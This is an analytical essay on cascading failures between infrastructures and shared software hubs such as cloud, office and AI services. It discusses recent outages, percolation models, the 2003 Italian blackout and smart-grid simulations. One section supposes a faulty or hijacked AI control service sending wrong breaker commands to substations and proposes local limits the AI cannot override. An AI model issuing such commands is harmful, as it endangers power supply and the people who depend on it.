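Claude had a wider failure at about the same time. 24 Канал reports that users could not log in or open the main interface, and that the programming tool Claude Code and the developer platform also had trouble. It cites about 4,100 complaints from Germany and 3,500 from France, and says nobody knew whether the failure was connected to Microsoft. If it was, it probably spread through a login system or another hidden supplier, and it would be a rare example of a general-purpose office service bringing down an AI service. Until Anthropic confirms a connection, it is safer to treat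 these as two separate failures that happened close together, as with the FAA and Chase.

### The cases against the predictions

| Case | What the hub lost | Who lost work | Duration | Growth inside the hub | Damage returning from infrastructures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows copies that received one file, 8.5 million machines | Airlines, banks, hospitals, emergency call centers | 78 minutes for the file, about ten days for repairs | No, all copies failed from one cause | None reported |
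| AWS, October 2025 | A database address in one region, then server launches and load balancers | Apps, banks, payment firms, a tax authority | About 14 hours | Yes, from service to service | None reported |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Over 80% of North American gateway servers | Governments, hospitals, police, companies | Nearly 24 hours | Yes, through redirected load | None reported, but customers' retries delayed recovery |
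| FAA, November 2026 | Stable data at 17 of 22 centers | Airlines and passengers | Under 5 hours | Yes, a flood of messages | None reported |
| Chase, November 2026 | Part of one bank's processing | Its customers and banks paying them | Less than a day | None reported | None reported |
| Claude models, June 2026 | Two models, for all customers | Unnamed companies in several sectors | At least 13 days | No, one order | None reported |

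In the CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft outages, many sectors lost service within minutes or hours, which matches the first prediction. The second prediction, that systems fail in rounds, has support only inside single organizations, where Amazon's services, Microsoft's gateways and the FAA's network failed this way. Between infrastructures, the outages seem to have spread in one direction, from the hub to many sectors. No case shows a bank, port or power grid failing because another infrastructure had lost the hub, and none shows the hub losing servers because of such a failure.

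The growth inside the hubs makes large values of D more common than a list of first causes would suggest. In the earlier list of yearly events, an engineer would have entered Microsoft's 14% of missing capacity as harmless because it was below the running example's 24% limit. But the outage would have passed that limit, and if several infrastructures had depended fully on those gateways, all of them would have collapsed.

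These sectors plainly do not depend fully on these services, and the outage gives a rough upper limit on how much they do. If half of North America's substations had needed Exchange Online to operate, with no fallback, losing over 80% of the gateways would have stopped about 40% of the substations. Accounts of the outage describe lost email and delayed work, but no loss of electricity supply. If even a 1% loss of substations would have reached the news, q for power on this service is below about 0.013. The limit is looser for payments and flights, because a delay of some hours is harder to distinguish from ordinary disruption.

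This limit applies to an email service. An AI layer that proposed switching actions would sit much closer to the equipment, and its q could be larger or smaller. The June withdrawal is the better guide to AI. No infrastructure failure was reported in at least thirteen days, which fits the inventory of present uses, where nearly every entry was advisory or had a fallback. This could be because few critical sites relied on the two models, so q was near zero, or because some did but moved to another model before the loss hurt them, so h was high. An event that removed every provider at once would do little harm in the first case and much more in the second, because the sites would have no other model to switch to. The two cases look the same from outside, since only the operators know which sites switched and how long it took.

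The cases contain almost no information about s, because the hubs kept their electricity and network connections in all of them. The best evidence that data centers eventually fail without power still comes from physical incidents where the damage began outside the provider, such as the cable fault in London and the drone strikes in the Gulf. In those incidents, a hub lost capacity after its support failed. Neither these incidents nor the outages show the other half of the loop, in which a hub's failure causes an infrastructure to fail and that infrastructure then stops supporting the hub.

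With q at its upper limit of 0.013 and s = 1, the loop would multiply a small loss by about 1.01, which is too little to detect in an outage. A reliance of 0.3 would multiply the loss by 1.4, which good hourly records might reveal. Investigators can therefore use today's outages to rule out a strong loop, but they probably won't detect a weak one until reliance has grown several times over.

### Outages that nobody hears about

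The cases above are well known because the faults spread. Suppose a provider has 1,000 faults a year and contains 995 of them. If the press covers only the other five, someone who studies the coverage will conclude that faults always spread, when only 0.5% do. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the affected products, said that the gateway component had gone through roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures, none of which would appear in a list like the one above.

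This selection most distorts estimates of how much damage grows inside hubs. Three of the six cases grew a great deal, but that share is not the chance that a fault grows, which an analyst can estimate only by also counting the faults that were contained. The Claude trackers give some idea of the proportions. They list more than 200 incidents, compared with a few that reached a list of the year's worst.

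The outage record can also lead to underestimating the risk. No outage has yet brought down several infrastructures through a shared software hub, but 20 years without one rule out only yearly chances of collapse above about 14%, just as a switch-off test in which all 20 sites keep working rules out only failure rates above about 14%. The early years also count for less because reliance on shared services was lower then.

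Counts of user complaints make outages that hit consumers look larger than those that hit operators. A platform such as Downdetector records reports from people who notice that an app does not work, but it may miss an outage that disrupts a substation or forces a freight terminal to switch to paper for two hours. The 7.7 million reports for Microsoft reflect annoyance among office workers and cannot be used to estimate the share of critical sites that came close to stopping.

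Companies also write most of the accounts themselves. L3Harris, the router maker and the FAA each had money or reputation at stake in whose equipment caused the flood. Microsoft changed its explanation for the missing capacity within a week. Official inquiries can compel fuller answers, but they usually start after a visible disaster and concentrate on its cause, so they seldom record which sites lost the service and kept working. Those sites belong in the denominator of r, and operators can count them without running a test only during an outage. A regulator would get a direct estimate of r by asking every operator, after each large outage, which sites lost the service and which of those stopped.

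## Judging how far to trust the model's answer

No outage has yet shown the later rounds of a cascade between infrastructures, so an analyst has to rely on the model's rules for them. Each rule pushes the answer in a direction the analyst can usually work out. The 2003 blackout in Italy, which motivated the theory, is a good starting point because investigators reconstructed it in detail.

### Italy, September 28, 2003

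At 3:01 a.m., a heavily loaded Swiss power line arced to a tree and tripped. Its load moved to a second Swiss line, which could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes. The operators did not know about that limit, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators. Ten minutes after the first fault, the Swiss control center phoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports. The proper remedy was to switch off Italy's storage pumps, which were drawing about 3,500 MW. At 3:25 the second line also arced to a tree. The remaining connections to Italy tripped within about 12 seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. Johnson counts more than 56 million people affected, 30,000 of them trapped on trains.

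The percolation literature uses this event as evidence of a two-way cascade. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Buldyrev, Havlin and their co-authors write that the communication and transport networks failed, which accelerated the failure of the grid. The official record supports a weaker claim. At 6:31 a.m., three hours after the collapse, the control center in Rome could no longer monitor the Florence area and northern Rome because a telecom company's network was down. At 8:50 it also lost the ability to monitor Naples and Palermo. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on the restoration time and that the second made it harder to coordinate the work in the south.

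Communications failures therefore slowed the repair, but the grid had already collapsed for electrical reasons. Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, also place the feedback in the restoration phase. Their simulation of the Italian grid and the country's research internet passes failures only from power to communications. A well-known map shows failures jumping back and forth between Italian power stations and servers, but Stanley (2010) captions it as a cartoon. The map was made by running the model on the two real networks, with each server tied to the nearest power station.

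If the Italian pattern is typical, a modeler should let the loss of communications, or of an AI layer, lower the repair rate γ as well as stop nodes. Italy's restoration plan limited the slowdown in repairs because local crews could carry out its first stages without any communication, beginning with 24 hydroelectric and gas units that could start without the grid. The last customers still waited more than 18 hours for power.

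### Islands that keep working

On May 20, 1993, most of Italy had also split from the European grid after a series of line trips, losing 4,100 MW of imports. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and some customers, the frequency settled at 48.8 hertz (50 is normal), and the separated grid kept running. In 2003, the overload had already lowered the voltage in the north, power stations tripped one after another, and the separated grid failed.

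The two events look nearly alike on a map of connections. The giant-component rule would count Italy as failed both times, which is incorrect for 1993. The result is correct for 2003, but the rule reaches it for the wrong reason.

The rule that a node needs a path to the giant component causes the whole collapse in the running example. Without it, losing 24% of the AI sites would stop only their direct partners, which make up 24% of each infrastructure. The rule overstates the damage for a freight depot with its own stock and trucks, which can serve its town until the stock runs out. It is close to correct for a payment site that must reach the customer's bank.

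Buldyrev, Havlin and colleagues accept the criticism for power grids, where operators can split the network into islands to stop a cascade. They also describe a version in which a fragment survives if it has at least s* nodes. When s* is small the decline is smooth, and when s* is 1 the coupled system behaves like a single network. The modeler can ask operators for the smallest area they can run alone and use its number of nodes as s*.

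### Real wiring is not random

Random wiring biases the result in two opposite directions. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) used a map of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of 2.4 links per node. For two fully dependent random networks with that average, the formula 2.4554/k gives a threshold of 1.01, which means the networks could not hold together even undamaged.

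One reason is that about 9% of the nodes in such a random network have no links at all. The formula also assumes that the two networks are wired independently, but communication cables often follow power lines, and a second network that breaks in the same places as the first adds little damage. Korkali and colleagues modeled this overlap by using a copy of the power grid as the communication network and then rewiring 10% of the links at random.

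Geography biases the model in the opposite direction. The same researchers compared the Polish grid with four artificial networks of equal size: a square lattice, a random network, a regular network and one with a few very highly connected hubs. In both kinds of cascade they ran, the lattice and the real grid were the most fragile, and the network with hubs was the most robust. A random network used in place of a grid would therefore look too sturdy on its own, but it may look too weak once it is coupled to a second, independently wired network. The analyst needs the actual maps of both networks to tell which error is larger.

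### Connectivity against power flow

Electricity follows every available path, in proportions set by the physical properties of the lines. When one line trips, its current shifts to parallel lines, which can overload in turn, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles from the last.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a measure based on network connections with simulated power failures. They used 40 control areas of the Eastern Interconnection, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test grid. From each they removed up to ten nodes, chosen at random or by a rule such as "most power passing through." For every removal they calculated the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated overloaded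 lines switching off and the flows readjusting, and recorded how much customer demand went unserved.

| How the ten nodes were chosen | Average blackout | Correlation of connectivity loss with blackout size |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 0.21 |
| Most power passing through | 72% | 0.55 |
| Least power passing through | 5% | 0.29 |

Across all simulations in the 40 areas, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48, so connectivity loss accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. For random failures, the case the cascade model usually treats, it accounts for about 4%. Connectivity loss predicted little more than the minimum size of the blackout. Many removals that reduced connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts.

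Connectivity alone can therefore badly understate the damage inside a power grid, while the giant-component rule overstates it where disconnected islands keep running. The blackout sizes are also simulated, using a linear approximation of power flow and simplified protection equipment, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the two methods disagree than that either is correct.

A node in the cascade model works fully or not at all, but a power line can run at 60% or 110% of its rating. Percolation researchers have studied partial loading with overload models, in which each node can carry up to 1 + α times its normal load. If four equal lines share a load and one trips, each of the others has to carry a third more, so they survive only if α is at least 1/3. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, such systems collapse abruptly when α is small and decline smoothly when it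 is large. A system with little spare capacity can therefore collapse abruptly even without dependency links.

The order of failures also matters in overload models. If a simulation removes one overloaded line at a time and recalculates the flows, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, with many small events and a few huge ones, as real blackouts do. If it removes all the overloaded components at once, most blackouts are either small or nearly total. The star equations have no flows to recalculate and resemble the second kind of simulation. At least for power, a modeler should therefore distrust the result that an infrastructure must end up either mostly working or completely failed.

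### When more coupling lowers the risk

In the star model, a dependency link can only pass on failure. An operator who installs an AI service presumably expects it to prevent some failures, but the equations have no term for prevented failures.

Korkali and colleagues tested the effect of such a term. They connected a fraction q of the Polish grid's nodes to the communication network and placed a control center at the node that lies on the largest number of shortest paths. Once a minute, the center collects readings from every node it can reach, calculates the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends out the commands. They ran three versions of this model, along with the percolation model of two dependent networks.

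| Version | If a grid node loses power | If a communication node fails | Effect of raising q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal smart grid | Its communication node runs on batteries | Does not occur | Fewer large blackouts |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Its communication node may fail, in proportion to the demand cut there | The center can no longer see or control that grid node, which keeps running | Fewer large blackouts |
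| Vulnerable smart grid | As in the non-ideal version | Generation and demand at that grid node stop | More large blackouts |
| Percolation model | Its partner fails | Its partner fails | More collapses |

They simulated 1,000 random failures for each setting, and the main comparison began with 5% of the nodes out of service. The best value of q was always 0 or 1. The published version of the paper, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), also concludes that coupling did harm only in the extreme case where a communication failure immediately causes a grid failure.

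Whether the control link helps or harms overall depends on what a substation does when the link fails. If the substation keeps running without it, the link can only help. If the substation stops, the link also transmits failures. This is the quantity r from the inventory of dependencies. Korkali's q doesn't account for it, because it is the share of nodes that have a connection, whatever happens when the connection fails, whereas q in the star model is the share of nodes that stop.

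A short calculation combines the two effects. Let u be the share of substations connected to the AI layer, and r the chance that a connected one stops when the layer fails, so that the star's q is ur. Suppose N disturbances a year would spread without help, each costing a share L of the grid, and the layer prevents a share bu of them. If the whole layer fails R times a year, the expected yearly loss is

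NL(1 − bu) + Rru.

Connecting more substations lowers the loss only if NLb is greater than Rr. If N = 4, L = 5% and b = 25%, all invented values, and R = 0.55, the combined rate of the layer-wide failures in the earlier table of hypothetical events, then r must be below about 9%. In the example of 1,000 substations, r for automatic switching was 10% in the low case and 40% in the high case, so the switching service would do more harm than good in both. The formula treats all outages as equally long and leaves out fragmentation. Including fragmentation would make the second term larger.

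Two features of the Polish test favor coupling. The grid at q = 0 has no control center, while real grids already have control software and trained operators, so an AI layer would add less than the simulation suggests. The failures also start in the grid, so the test leaves out the main danger with an AI layer made of copies, which is that the whole layer fails from a cause of its own. Paul Hines is an author of both this study and the 2010 comparison, so they are not independent checks on the percolation approach.

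Even so, the criticism is sound. Buldyrev, Havlin and their co-authors say their models are meant to show which behaviors are possible and why, and they do not claim to predict how particular systems behave. They argue that a model with every technical detail would have so many parameters that the mechanism would be hard to see. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't justify taking a threshold from the theory and applying it to a specific grid.

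### Operators who act during the cascade

The model also assumes that nobody intervenes, which overstates the damage if people or software have time to act. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) presents a control policy for a grid and communication network that need each other. The policy first identifies the nodes that are certain to fail because they have lost their connection, then redistributes power so that the remaining communication nodes have enough and no line overloads. In many of the scenarios tested, the result was close to the best possible. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* covers another strategy, which is to shut down some lightly loaded nodes right after the initial failure, and reports that there is an optimal number to shut down.

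The 2003 Italian blackout shows the limits of such remedies. Operators had 24 minutes to use an effective one but used a weaker one, and after the second line tripped they had only seconds. A modeler should therefore count an intervention only if operators have practiced it and can finish it before the next failure. During the fast electrical part of a cascade, the assumption that nobody intervenes is nearly true for human operators, but automatic load shedding can still act.

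### Wrong commands instead of silence

The model assumes that a failed AI site sends nothing, but a faulty or hijacked site might keep sending commands. Of the model's assumptions, this is the most likely to make its results for an AI layer too optimistic.

Most fallbacks start when the service stops responding. If it responds wrongly, the older software stays idle and the crews are not called out. In the low case for the 1,000 substations, an outage of the AI service would stop 15 of the 150 automatically switched sites. If the service instead ordered all 150 to open their breakers, all of them could stop. For this event, q is at least 0.15 instead of 0.015, and good fallbacks do not reduce it unless something detects the error.

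The affected substations would not be a random sample either, because a service that misjudges a heat wave would probably make its worst errors where the lines carry the most power. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, losing the ten busiest nodes cut off more than three times as much demand as losing ten random ones. Percolation theory's models of targeted attack cover part of this problem, but they treat failed nodes as removed and therefore passive, whereas a wrongly commanded node can push current onto its neighbors.

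The best protection is a local limit that the AI service cannot override, such as a relay that blocks a command to open a line when the parallel line is already full. An analyst can represent this limit by multiplying the 150 by the share of wrong commands that would get past it. Nobody has published that share for an AI system in a control room, so a cautious analyst would simulate the cascade with both a high and a low value.

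### Abrupt collapse in the laboratory

One prediction of the theory has now passed a physical test, reported by Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*. The test used the two heat-coupled layers discussed with the lattices, which change gradually when separate and abruptly when coupled. The layers are thin films of indium oxide, which lose their electrical resistance when cooled to around 3 kelvin. The films are uneven, so different spots change state at different temperatures, and a film conducts without resistance only while superconducting spots form a connected path across it. That path corresponds to the giant component. Heat acts as the dependency link, because a spot that loses superconductivity warms the spot above or below it and can disable that spot too.

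The abrupt change appeared only with currents above about 15 microamperes, because with smaller currents the spots gave off too little heat. So the experiment matches the theory, in which the change goes from gradual to abrupt as dependence grows stronger.

The coupled films also showed hysteresis, meaning that they had to cool below the temperature at which they had failed before they became superconducting again. The restart calculation for the AI layer and the grid gave a similar gap, with values of q at which a running system survives but a stopped one cannot restart.

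The experiment shows that mutual dependence can turn two gradual declines into one sudden collapse in a physical system. It does not provide a threshold for infrastructure, because the films have no operators, batteries or second suppliers, and heat reaches the opposite film at every spot, whereas many substations could keep running without an AI service.

A newer simulation shows that physical details can change the result. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) varied how far heat spreads on a lattice of 100 by 100 nodes. They found the same three types of transition as in the abstract lattices: gradual at short range, a spreading hole at intermediate range, and a sudden collapse of the whole system at long range. But in the two-layer version, spreading heat over a long range could make the system more stable as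 it warmed, because the same amount of heat has less effect on each spot when it covers a larger area. In the abstract models, by contrast, a dependency link is equally strong at any length.

The abstract assumption may suit an AI layer better in this respect, since a substation that cannot work without an answer stops whether the data center is 10 or 1,000 kilometers away. Redirected traffic behaves more like heat. If a failed site's work is split evenly among three sites of the same size, each gets 33% more, while splitting it among thirty gives each about 3% more. Long links could then protect the hub from overload while still exposing distant customers to its failure. Yadid and colleagues present their differences from the abstract models as predictions for future experiments.

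### Reading a published claim

Comparisons with real infrastructure remain scarce. Of the 31 studies in Mahabadi and colleagues' review, which ended in 2021, 27 described networks by their layout alone, seven included time and one allowed feedback between nodes. A recent simulation of Europe's internet exchanges by Shreedhar and colleagues uses real locations but follows failures only from the grid to the exchanges. None of this work measured q and s in two real infrastructures and then predicted an outage.

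The answers to six questions show how far to trust a claim about a shared AI layer. The table applies the questions to two claims that seem to contradict each other. The first, from the running example, is that losing 24% of the AI sites brings down four infrastructures. The second, from Korkali and colleagues, is that more coupling makes a grid safer.

| Question | Losing 24% of AI sites causes collapse | More coupling makes a grid safer |
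|---|---|---|
| Which q, and where does it come from? | The share of nodes that stop; set to 1 by assumption | The share of nodes with a control link; varied from 0 to 1 |
| Which initial damage? | Random AI sites, with no yearly rate | Random grid nodes, 5% in the main test |
| What feedback? | Every AI site needs all four infrastructures, but long chains are excluded | Power loss can disable communication nodes in two of the three versions |
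| What delay? | None | Control acts once a minute; batteries never run out in the ideal version |
| What does the service do while it works? | Nothing | Relieves overloaded lines |
| What did the authors check the result against? | Simulations with the same rules | Other simulations, on a real grid map |

The answers show that both claims can be true, because they concern different events. The first describes a hub that fails in a system with no fallback, and the second describes a working control network that helps a damaged grid. Neither gives the risk for a grid that uses an AI service today. To estimate that risk, an analyst would need r from a switch-off test, the yearly rate of layer-wide failures, and a count of the disturbances the service has stopped. The last number is the easiest to exaggerate, because operators can only estimate what would have happened without the service, and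 vendors benefit from a high figure.
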